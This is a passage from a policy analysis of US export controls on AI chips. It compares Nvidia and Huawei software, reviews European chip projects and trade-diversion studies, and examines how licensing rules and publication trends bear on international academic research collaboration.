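A buyer also has to consider software. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its processors, and developers have built on it since 2007. Most of them now write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which hides the details of the chip. The framework breaks a model into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and runs each one using a short program called a kernel, which has to suit the arithmetic units and memory of a particular chip. Nvidia users have a large library of well-tested kernels.

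Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. If a kernel is missing or slow, the developer has to write a better one or wait for Huawei to do so. Training on thousands of chips also requires dividing the work among them, and an arrangement that suits Nvidia's network may leave Huawei's chips idle. The developer then has to check that the model still learns properly. India's weather forecasters met a similar problem when they moved their program from a Cray to the PARAM.

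Even experts have struggled to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A university in Malaysia or Brazil is unlikely to get as much help from Huawei.

These problems add to the cost of weaker hardware. At the assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950. If poor software meant that the buyer could use only half as large a share of the Ascend's theoretical speed as of the B300's, the same work would cost almost seven times as much on the Ascend.

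Switching to Chinese chips should get easier as more people use them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years but will train on Chinese ones when they have to. Training on Huawei's chips exposes faults that the company can correct, and many Chinese companies publish their models and code. Later buyers in other countries would benefit from the corrections and the published work without having paid for either. This gives some support to critics who warned that export limits would eventually help Huawei find customers abroad, although Huawei would still have to make enough chips to supply them.

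Moving from Nvidia to AMD involves some of the same work. The switch can lower prices and shorten waiting times, but it does not reduce dependence on the US government.

### European processors

Europe's efforts to build its own processors also began before the caps. The EU launched the European Processor Initiative in 2018, and the French company SiPearl grew out of it a year later. SiPearl finished the design of its first processor, Rhea1, in July 2025, years behind schedule.

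Rhea1, a general-purpose processor with 80 cores, will go into a part of JUPITER that handles scientific programs unsuited to Nvidia's chips, so it will not replace any of those chips. TSMC manufactures Rhea1 in Taiwan. A European AI chip made there could still fall under the foreign direct product rule if it were powerful enough.

A newer project, DARE, is more directly aimed at AI. EuroHPC JU started it in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million for the first three years. It is developing three chips based on the open RISC-V standard, including one from the Dutch company Axelera for running AI models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies thought second-tier countries could achieve this kind of partial independence. But Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year alone, so DARE is unlikely to produce a rival to Nvidia's best chips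 soon.

The gigafactories could give European chip designers a first large customer. Their operators may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups, but they also have to compete on price and performance, and the tender rewards using the latest technology. An operator with private investors to repay will probably buy few unproven chips.

### Who sold to China when American companies could not

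Economists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied how US export controls on China affected exporters in other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) matches four rounds of US controls between June 2020 and November 2023 with monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The figures cover 32 categories of goods, including finished chips, wafers and chipmaking machines.

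They compared exports before and after the controls, to China and to other countries, and for restricted and unrestricted goods. Suppose, for illustration, that European exports of restricted machines to China double, while exports of unrestricted goods to China rise by 20 percent and all exports to other countries stay level. The method attributes to the controls only the growth in restricted exports beyond the growth in unrestricted ones. In this example, that is 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67, or an increase of 67 percent.

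Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls cut US exports of the restricted chips to China by 21 percent. Exports of chipmaking equipment from the other countries rose by 66 percent on average, an increase of about $11.5 billion a year. They rose by 139 percent from the EU and 65 percent from Japan, and Singapore's exports rose as well. The increase became visible after about eight months and lasted. US equipment exports showed no statistically significant change.

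Taiwan was the exception, with lower exports of both chips and equipment, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry. Taiwan's result also bears on the 21 percent figure, because many chips designed by American companies go straight from Taiwanese factories to their buyers and don't appear in US export statistics. Customs categories also mix AI processors with ordinary chips. Sales of the most advanced American designs could therefore have fallen by much more than 21 percent.

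The estimate for equipment probably includes some growth caused by China's own expansion rather than by the controls. The method removes general changes in trade between Europe and China, but not a rise in Chinese demand for the specific machines that the United States restricted. China was subsidizing new chip factories at the time, and its companies had reason to buy early because the Netherlands and Japan were preparing restrictions too. Chinese imports of equipment nearly doubled in December 2023 from a year earlier. If European machines had merely replaced American ones, US exports should have fallen clearly.

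*The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) concludes that controls by one country may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them. That holds for chipmaking equipment, which China could buy from capable suppliers in Europe and Japan. For finished chips, other countries' sales to China rose at first but then declined. A partner country refused Nvidia's processors would face a situation more like China's with finished chips, because it would have hardly anyone else to buy from. However, the study measures what third countries sold to China, not how those countries would replace chips that they were themselves denied, and its data end five months before Washington announced the caps.

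The results also show why the United States needs its allies to join its export controls. European and Japanese companies earned more when American controls left them free to sell, so governments that join would give up some of their companies' sales. In return, those governments could ask for reliable access to American chips.

### How far partners are from supplying themselves

To show the scale of national programs, the last column of the table gives the time Nvidia would need to produce as much computing power as each program, at the company's expected average rate for 2026.

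| Site or program | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's production time |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 4 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 9 hours |
| India's national pool, late 2025 | 38,000, if each chip equals an H100 | 14 hours |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | 81,000 | 1.3 days |
| Seven EU gigafactories, phase 1 minimum | 220,000 | 3.5 days |
| Seven EU gigafactories, phase 2 minimum | 600,000 | 9.5 days |
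| Huawei's entire output, 2026 | 880,000 | 14 days |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.5 million | 24 days |

The public programs are small, regardless of who made their chips. At their final minimum size, all seven gigafactories together would have 40 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity. Operators may build more than the minimum but would get no extra EU money for it.

Complete national totals are harder to find, because private companies own most AI computers and rarely publish their size. Of the computing power listed in a catalog that Epoch AI compiled in early 2025, about 75 percent was in the United States, 15 percent in China, and 10 percent in all other countries. The catalog covered only a minority of the world's AI computers, and large sites have opened since.

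The Commission's claims suggest an upper limit on the EU's current AI computing power. Stan reports that the gigafactories would more than double it. If that means adding seven sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the EU now has fewer than 700,000, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. Quartz (2026) attributes the doubling to the gigafactories and the AI Factories together, which would make the limit somewhat higher.

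These totals count chips by location. If they counted chips by the designer's country instead, the partners' share would be close to zero. If the United States stopped all chip exports, JUPITER, Alps and India's pool would keep running, and their owners could still train models of moderate size, but they could not keep pace with the leading developers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s a year by 2028, more than 150 times the final minimum capacity of all seven gigafactories combined.

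## How chip limits reach joint research projects

Academic researchers run many of their largest computations on shared machines, so one refused license can affect projects in several countries. Export rules can also restrict who uses a machine remotely and what American universities show their foreign colleagues. Since November 2026, a university in Malaysia or Brazil has needed a US license even for a single server with Nvidia H100s. Most of the evidence about research is still forecasts, because the 2025 caps never applied and the 2026 rule is only weeks old.

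### Why the exclusion for fundamental research does not cover hardware

US export law does not control technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. For example, if a Brazilian and an American university develop a faster way to train AI models, they can exchange their results and code without a license as long as they intend to publish them. They lose this exclusion if they agree to keep the method secret for a sponsor.

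The exclusion applies only to information. Anyone, including a Chinese company, can read a published method, so requiring a license for the Brazilian partner would achieve little. After an experiment ends, a processor's owner can use it for other work, sell it or rent it out. A supplier therefore needs a license to ship H100s to the Brazilian university, even if the project publishes everything. The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that someone brings into a project, such as a chipmaker's confidential designs.

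In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models but left published weights uncontrolled, partly so that small independent groups could study model safety. Researchers could also have trained a published model further without triggering the control, up to a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the computation used to train Apertus, the Swiss language model. A laboratory with few chips could have adapted a strong published model, but it would still have needed a large cluster to study how such models develop during training.

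### Europe's shared supercomputers in January 2025

When the United States announced its country caps, EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, had commissioned nine machines. Five were in second-tier countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), three planned machines, in Greece, Poland and Hungary, were also outside the exempt group. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the limits might affect "current and forthcoming supercomputing capacity" in several member states. The Commission planned to consult governments and industry before taking its concerns to Washington.

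The caps would have left installed chips in place, but Holger Hoos, who helped found a confederation of European AI laboratories, worried about upgrades. He expected any AI Factory built at that time to be out of date within three years. On that estimate, a machine that opened in 2025 would have needed new processors around 2028. BIS had set the caps only through 2027, so the machine's owner could not have known what limit would apply to the upgrade.

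Hoos saw no reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg, and he warned that the incoming Trump administration might extend the limits to Germany too. He considered whether Europe might retaliate by withholding the lithography machines that American chipmakers need from the Dutch company ASML, but he feared this could severely damage or even destroy ASML. DigitalEurope, a trade association, preferred negotiation and proposed a new EU-US council on critical technologies.

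Philippe Notton, head of the processor company SiPearl, called the controls "very good news" because they might persuade governments to invest in European chips, an investment from which his company stood to gain. He also wanted EU research funding to favor software that does not depend on Nvidia's CUDA. This would help partners with different makes of chip share code, but researchers would have to spend time rewriting programs that already work.

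These were all expectations, which Science|Business published three days after the announcement.

The rule's wording might also have caused problems for shared machines in exempt countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered where the chips' owner was headquartered. EuroHPC JU owns its largest supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, but is headquartered in Luxembourg. On a strict reading, new chips for JUPITER would not have qualified for the exemption, even though a German research center runs the machine. BIS might have accepted the German center as the relevant buyer or granted a license, but it never had to decide.

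### One joint project under the 2025 rule

Suppose a Portuguese, a German and an American university planned to train an open language model together under the AI Diffusion Rule as written. The Portuguese university first wants 512 H100s, with a combined TPP of 8.1 million. That is less than a third of the yearly license-free allowance, so the purchase needs no license, but the university cannot buy through a distributor. The exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security because the shipment exceeds 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

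The partners then decide they need 4,000 H100s in Portugal. That order would require a license and use 8 percent of the country's cap. BIS would presume approval if the cap still had room. The university could avoid the license by buying 1,700 chips each calendar year, but it would not reach 4,000 until the third year. A researcher with a three-year grant could hardly wait that long.

If Portugal bought a shared machine as large as the biggest AI Factories, with 25,000 H100s, it would use half the cap. A second machine of the same size would leave nothing for other licensed buyers.

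The table compares these clusters. The last column shows how long each would take to train a model like Apertus, running at one-third of its theoretical speed.

| Cluster in a second-tier country | Treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule | Time to train a model like Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, one server | No license | 38 years |
| 512 H100s | No license | 7 months |
| 1,700 H100s | No license, but uses up the year's allowance | 9 weeks |
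| 4,000 H100s | License; 8 percent of the cap | 4 weeks |
| 25,000 H100s | License; half of the cap | 4 days |

The partners could also have trained the model on a German machine, which the Portuguese researchers could have used over a network. Under the exemption, the German owner could not have rented them enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but an ordinary research project would not come close to that limit. JUPITER would need about ten weeks to perform that many operations at one-third of its theoretical speed, even if it did nothing else.

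The project would therefore probably have gone ahead under the limits, but they would have given the partners a reason to put the large machine in Germany, where the German center would decide when the Portuguese researchers could use it. Portugal would also have missed the chance to train its own staff to run such a machine.

### Whether most university orders were small enough

When it announced the rule, the White House said orders of up to about 1,700 advanced processors needed no license. It said the "overwhelming majority" of orders were smaller than that, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. It gave no figures, but other evidence suggests the claim was right for individual universities. Poland had only about 5,000 advanced chips in total, and the director of a Portuguese supercomputing center said a purchase of 1,000 H100s would have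 been national news.

However, the number of orders is a misleading measure of shared computing, because a single order may be for a supercomputer that serves researchers across a continent. The Alps supercomputer in Switzerland has more than six times as many processors as the annual allowance permitted. The largest AI Factories, with about 25,000 processors each, would have needed almost 15 times the allowance. A rule could therefore exempt nearly every university order and still require licenses for most of the computing power that academic researchers use.

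The new rule's faster handling of small orders was an improvement, as the White House said, in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where buyers had needed licenses since 2023. Universities in Portugal and Poland had not needed licenses, so the rule only added certificates and reports to their purchases.

### Universities in the five countries named in 2026

The November 2026 license requirement applies to universities in the five countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes an exemption only for American-owned companies, which does not cover the University of Malaya or the University of São Paulo. An American university with a campus in Singapore might qualify if BIS counts universities as companies.

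For small academic purchases, the new rule is stricter than the 2025 rule would have been. BIS removed the license-free allowance when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian university that could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a license now needs one for a server with eight. The requirement also covers older chips such as Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The A100 was the third most popular chip in AI research in 2022, according to Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023).

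BIS may well approve most university applications, since a public university with a small cluster is an unlikely front for a Chinese buyer. But the delay could still harm projects, because a research grant usually has to be spent by a certain date. A supplier may also decide that selling one server isn't worth applying for a license. More is at stake in Brazil's planned purchase of a federal supercomputer, because many laboratories could depend on that one license.

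The rule threatens these universities' ability to own machines more than their access to computing, because they can still rent computing time from American cloud companies. Renting suits a group that needs many chips for a few weeks, but it can cost more than owning for a group that computes all year. Renting also leaves the university with no equipment when the grant ends.

No one has measured any of this harm yet. Until the comment period closes on January 19, 2027, universities and research associations can ask BIS for an academic exemption or a new small-order allowance.

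### Remote use by partners

A researcher who cannot buy chips may be able to log in to a partner's computer. In BIS's traditional view, no export takes place when foreign researchers run software on a server in the United States, provided they cannot download it and receive no controlled code or technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the November 2026 rule restricts such remote use but does not end it. A Thai university, for example, can still use a computer in California or Germany.

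The new restriction concerns organizations based in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It depends on a researcher's employer, not nationality, so it could affect a German professor employed by Tsinghua University in Beijing but not a Chinese scientist employed by a German university. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes refers to "companies" in these places and sometimes to "an entity". A Chinese university is an entity even if it is not a company, so a careful computing center would probably apply the limit to it. BIS's summary of the rule mentions an exemption for commercial recommender systems but no similar one for academic research.

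Few joint projects should exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. That many chips provide 6.6 million processor hours a year. A Chinese partner awarded 100,000 hours would use the equivalent of 11 H100s running all year. But the same award would also cover 1,000 H100s for 100 hours, which exceeds the threshold while the job runs. The counting method therefore matters a great deal to academic centers, which award time in hours. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way data centers add up their capacity among the issues to raise in comments.

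Connecting machines could make it harder to count the computing power that Chinese partners use. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a draft of the law on AI gigafactories, proposes a federated network of public computing centers. Separate centers that only accept the same user accounts would probably not count as one data center under the US rule. If the centers shared workloads and copied data as a single system, BIS could add up the computing power that Chinese partners used at every site.

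### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

The United States can also require a license when nothing leaves the country. If an American laboratory releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, which can include showing them a confidential design, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Running a program on a controlled chip does not by itself give the user controlled technology, so a Malaysian doctoral student in California can train a model on the university's H100s without a license. Work on chip design is more likely to expose the student to controlled technology, because a manufacturer may share confidential information with the laboratory. BIS excluded deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States) from the license requirement it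 created for advanced chips in 2022, but older controls on chip technology continued to apply.

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have restricted access to unpublished model weights, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted people employed by organizations based in the United States or the 18 exempt places. An Indian scientist employed by an American university could have worked with the weights of a leading model, while a visitor still employed by an Indian university would have needed a license, which BIS would have refused by default. Few academic projects would have been affected, since companies owned most of these models and seldom shared their weights. BIS never enforced this control and removed the category for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

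Chip limits restrict a Malaysian professor's laboratory in Kuala Lumpur much more than a Malaysian student's work in California. This difference could draw researchers to the United States, if they can get visas, and make it harder for their home universities to keep them.

### Projects that never start

A university's export compliance office may refuse a project that the law allows. The office is cautious because it takes the blame for a violation but loses little if a collaboration fails. The November 2026 rule gives the office more to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to examine their customers closely, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control. A computing center with few staff may find it easier to turn away every Chinese partner than to track how many chips each one uses.

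One respondent predicted such over-compliance when BIS first controlled advanced chips in 2022. It is hard to measure, because a researcher who expects a refusal may never submit a proposal. A drop in joint applications could also reflect visa problems, lost funding or political pressure.

China has faced chip limits longer than any partner country, but early reports on its laboratories also relied on forecasts. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to major Chinese supercomputing centers, accusing them of involvement in nuclear and hypersonic weapons programs. Civilian scientists used some of the same computers, including Tianhe-2, once the world's fastest, which had supported research on energy, the environment and new drugs. In January 2023, Science|Business quoted the analyst Paul Triolo, who expected the chip controls to hurt Chinese AI research within one or two years if the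 United States enforced them effectively. Chinese institutions had stockpiled A100 chips, which would delay the effect.

Science|Business asked several Chinese researchers about the controls and received no reply. Rebecca Arcesati, an expert on Chinese technology, suggested that dependence on American chips was too sensitive for them to discuss publicly. The article therefore has predictions from outside experts but no accounts from the laboratories. Two years later, DeepSeek released a highly capable model, so the controls had not stopped advanced AI work in China. But DeepSeek is a company with its own large supply of chips, so its success is little evidence of how university groups that depend on shared machines have fared.

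### Limits that European partners set

Europe also restricts who can take part in its computing projects. In the 2025 draft, the Council of the European Union tightened the safeguards on gigafactory consortia that include organizations from outside EuroHPC JU's participating states, some of which are not in the EU. It wanted to protect the EU's strategic assets, autonomy and security. Each consortium must be established in the EU for at least five years, and its coordinator must be a company or other legal body incorporated there. An American or Brazilian research institute would find it hard to join as an equal partner.

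European academics do not always get priority either. The draft lets governments give EuroHPC JU unused time on their AI Factories and gigafactories, and EuroHPC JU must offer that time mainly to start-ups and small companies for research or innovation. A university could benefit by working with such a company, but the project would also have to serve the company's interests. If the company wanted to keep the results secret, the partners would lose the American exclusion for fundamental research.

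A Brazilian laboratory that turned to Europe because it could not get an American license might face new restrictions there. Its best chance would probably be to find a European partner to apply for the computing time and lead the project. The Brazilian researchers could still contribute ideas and data, but they would have less say over which experiments to run.

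## What publication data show about international collaboration

Studies of publication data broadly show that Chinese and American scientists write fewer papers together than the growth of their output would predict, and that many other countries have strengthened their research ties with China. Their findings differ on whether the number of US-China papers has fallen and whether security policy explains the change. None isolates the effect of access to chips, and the most detailed study of partner countries follows their ties only to 2021, the year before the first chip controls.

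### How co-authorship measures collaboration

A paper usually counts as an international collaboration if its authors give addresses in at least two countries. Wagner and Cai (2026), in *Network Evolution and National Interests*, count each pair of countries once per paper, regardless of how many authors each country has. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, explains in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that it gives a joint paper less weight if authors from additional countries also took part.

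The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall because domestic research grew, even if no one withdrew from joint work. In Scopus, a large publication database, China's output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025 (Wagner 2026, *The Securitization of Science*). Wagner's figures imply that papers with foreign co-authors increased from 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23 to 18 percent because papers without foreign co-authors more than doubled.

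Shares also help in comparing countries of different sizes. Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France in 2021 and Tunisia wrote 52, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026). But France took part in 15 percent of Tunisia's collaborations and 5 percent of Italy's.

Publication data can take years to reflect a policy change. Wagner and Cai warn that scientists may have started a project as much as five years before its papers appear in a database. AI researchers often publish faster, at conferences. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that projects lasted about five months on average, based on a survey of 229 researchers who had published papers on large general-purpose models. Wagner and Cai leave out conference papers, so their data would miss the earliest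 signs of a change in AI collaboration.

Some effects don't appear in publication data. When caution prevents a partnership, there is no paper to count, as Wagner points out. Author lists also don't show whose computer was used. A Thai group that trains a model on a Californian cluster may thank the owner in a footnote without naming a co-author there.

### Whether US-China collaboration has fallen

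ASPI analyzed more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies and found that joint US-China work peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2024, when the data end. ASPI also calculates "collaboration intensity", which divides joint work by the geometric mean of the two countries' output. By this measure, US-China collaboration is heading back toward its 2005 level.

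Two other studies support 2019 as the turning point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers. Zhang found that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), and the study describes the years from 2022 to 2025 as a "strategic bifurcation". *Tracking Scientific Decoupling* (Palladini and Tartari, 2026) compared US-China semiconductor research papers with those from other international partnerships and found that US-China collaboration fell sharply after 2019. American companies that had relied more on Chinese partners then published as many papers as before, but fewer high-impact ones. Chinese institutions increased both the quantity and the quality of their work.

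For computer science, by contrast, Kamaruddin and Stek's *The Impact of US-China Technology Rivalry on the Global Scientific Research System* found that US-China collaboration had grown slowly but had not declined. Gallo and colleagues likewise found that the number of joint AI papers kept increasing until 2021, though more slowly than the two countries' output would predict.

Much of this disagreement may come from differences in field and counting method. ASPI covers more than computer science. It also weights its counts, so if more US-China papers included authors from Britain or Singapore, its total could fall while a simple count of papers rose. The decline is clearest relative to output and much less certain in absolute numbers. The US nonetheless remains China's largest research partner in ASPI's data, and Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that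 China is the strongest AI collaborator for each of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

ASPI links the turning point to US security policy, above all the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022 and mainly pursued academics who had not disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 million papers from all fields, adjusting for distance and for how much each city publishes. It found that the tendency of American and Chinese researchers to work together had been weakening since 2015, which suggests that the program may have accelerated the decline but did not start it.

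### Whether the pattern by field fits security policy

Wagner found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields she could compare. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, physics and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health fields. If security policy drove the decline, it should have been largest in fields with military uses. The years and the number of fields vary within her paper, so the order of the fields is more reliable than the exact figures.

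Wagner thinks researchers kept their most valuable partnerships despite the new obstacles and let weaker ones lapse. She also notes that China was expanding its own health research, which would lower the foreign share in those fields even if policy had not changed.

She also looked for signs of caution in the wording of computer science papers. The word "jamming" became 51 percent less common in papers with a Chinese address, while its use rose almost fivefold worldwide. But "drone" spread much faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere, as did sensitive terms on average. The sample also includes papers with no foreign co-author, so it is weak evidence about how joint projects adapted.

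Other evidence does suggest that sensitive fields suffered more. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year relative to the second and moved further from its earlier topics. Both effects were larger in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. However, the study defined high-risk fields by how many scientists had stopped publishing, so the comparison partly selects the fields that were already hardest hit.

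These results conflict less than they seem to. Wagner measured China's collaboration with all foreign countries. If a Chinese chip researcher replaced an American co-author with an Italian one, her measure would not change, while Palladini and Tartari would record a loss. "Computer science" and "engineering" are also broad categories, so their totals could obscure a steep fall in semiconductor collaboration. The evidence fits a policy that reduced work with Americans in some sensitive areas without isolating China from the rest of the world.

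*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. It measures the share of each paper's possible author pairs that are international. A paper with three authors in Brazil and one in the United States has six pairs, three of them international, so it scores 50 percent. In machine learning, the average dropped to 5 percent in 2020–2024, far below the other subfields. In computer vision, a different measure, the proportion of papers with any international collaboration, rose to 40 percent.

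Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that worsening US-China relations contributed to the drop in machine learning collaboration, but missing data could explain at least part of it. Their list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. The measured share of machine learning papers with industry authors also fell to 11 percent over the same period. Both measures depend on authors' addresses, so missing addresses could lower both.

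### Whether third countries gained or lost

Kamaruddin and Stek found that both allies and rivals of the United States have rapidly deepened their research ties with China since the first Trump administration. American collaboration with the rest of the world also grew, but more slowly than that of the other four largest producers of computer science research. Wu and colleagues date the shift earlier, finding that other countries generally preferred American partners to Chinese ones before 2010 and that this preference gradually reversed afterward.

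ASPI's results are more mixed. Italy's research ties with China have grown steadily since the early 2010s, while Britain's leveled off in 2021. Spending by Britain's main research funder on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Co-authorship therefore held up much better than funding, either because papers appear some time after the work is funded or because researchers found other funds.

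Gallo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on partner countries. They took almost 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and estimated how many joint papers each pair of countries would produce if collaboration were random. For each year, they generated 500 artificial networks that preserved, on average, every country's number of partners and joint papers. Each pair's score is the difference between its actual and expected numbers of joint papers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the artificial networks vary. A pair that wrote 150 papers when 100 were expected, with a standard deviation of 20, would score (150 − 100) ÷ 20 = 2.5.

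They did the same for citations and looked for countries whose scores with the United States or China rose or fell on both measures from 2000 to 2021. The table groups 13 of these countries by how the AI Diffusion Rule later classified them.

| Trend in AI research, 2000–2021 | Exempt in 2025 | Second tier in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the US, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany | None |
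| Toward both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan | Israel |
| Toward China, away from the US | South Korea, Taiwan | India, Poland, Singapore |

Brazil also moved toward China, but its ties with the United States showed no clear trend. A country can move away from another without writing fewer joint papers with it. India and the United States still collaborated more than the model predicted, though by a smaller margin than before.

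Third countries have thus gained partners, but their ties to the United States have not always weakened. Wagner and Cai found that the United States lay on the shortest chain of co-authorship between two other countries about 80 percent less often in 2024 than in 2003, mainly because more countries now publish with each other directly. When they took the number of papers into account, the United States kept nearly all of its central position. Partners also have few large alternatives. According to *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025), China, the EU or the United States took part in 90 percent of international collaborations in computer science.

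### Why these results do not measure chip access

Most of these studies concern China, and their results reflect several pressures at once. Visa rules alone could change co-authorship considerably, because researchers who move abroad keep working with former colleagues. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, reports that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54 percent of their later papers with US-based co-authors, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. If fewer people can move, joint papers will decline even if every laboratory has enough chips.

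Disputes between institutions can also reduce co-authorship. In March 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, appeared to ban papers from institutions under US sanctions. They withdrew the restriction after four days and apologized, but the China Association for Science and Technology said it would still not count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists. The Wire China reports that some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers. A fall in Chinese co-authorship at NeurIPS 2026 could therefore reflect the boycott.

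Comparing second-tier EU members, which the 2025 caps covered, with exempt members could show only the effect of expecting limits, because the caps never applied. Even that effect would be hard to establish. Poland was already moving away from the United States in AI research by 2021, while Germany was moving closer. Three of the four second-tier countries in the table were moving away, compared with two of the nine exempt ones. An analyst who ignored these trends could blame the caps for a change that began long before them.

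### A study that could isolate the effect

A better study would use countries where the license requirement took effect and compare projects that need many advanced chips with projects that need few, since visa rules and political tension should affect both. Researchers could measure how the gap between the two kinds of project changed, then subtract the change in that gap in countries without the requirement. The figures below are invented.

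| Share of papers with foreign co-authors | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed countries, many chips | 40% | 33% | −7 points |
| Licensed countries, few chips | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Comparison countries, many chips | 42% | 43% | +1 point |
| Comparison countries, few chips | 41% | 41% | 0 points |

In the licensed countries, projects with many chips lost 5 points more than other projects, while in the comparison countries they gained 1 point more. The estimated effect of the license requirement is therefore −5 − 1 = −6 points. This estimate is valid only if, without the requirement, the gap between the two kinds of project would have changed equally in both groups of countries. Researchers would first have to check that it did so in earlier years.

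For the five countries named in November 2026, Chile and Mexico could serve as comparisons for Brazil, Switzerland for Singapore, and the Philippines for Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The baseline period should end in 2025, because Washington's draft of a worldwide license requirement became public in early 2026 and could have changed plans. Ending it then would also exclude the NeurIPS boycott.

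Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where buyers have needed licenses since November 2023, would provide an earlier test. Qatar would be a poor comparison because it also had to negotiate for its chips. Researchers could combine countries that needed no license at the time, such as Malaysia, Brazil and Portugal, into a weighted average that matches the Gulf states' trends before licensing. They would have to allow for the Gulf states' heavy spending on AI, which could hide any harm from licensing. They should also check whether unreliable papers affect the Saudi results. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found that 14 percent of retracted papers with Saudi authors had no foreign coauthors, compared with 91 percent of those with Chinese authors.

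Sorting projects by the chips they used would be difficult because most papers don't report this information. Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 conference papers and found that only 24 percent named the type of processor and 17 percent gave the number, so researchers would have to ask the authors. They would also need many papers, because the median project used just four processors, and small projects can often run on weaker chips that need no license. Pooling papers from the five countries would help researchers get enough of them.

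A study should measure more than the share of papers with foreign co-authors. A Malaysian group that loses access to chips might stay in a project but stop leading it, so the study should also record the first and senior authors and whose computer they used. License decisions, awards of computing time and abandoned grant applications would show harm sooner than publications would, including harm to projects that never led to a paper.

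The Gulf comparison could produce results in 2027, when databases should include most of the relevant conference papers. It should cover research done between November 2023 and May 2025, because it was unclear after that whether the license requirement still applied. For the five newer countries, a useful estimate is unlikely before 2028, because a laboratory that fails to obtain a server in early 2027 would normally have presented its work at a conference late that year or in 2028. Journal articles could take until the end of 2031. An estimate made in 2028 could still understate the rule's effect, because many groups will be using chips they bought before the rule.
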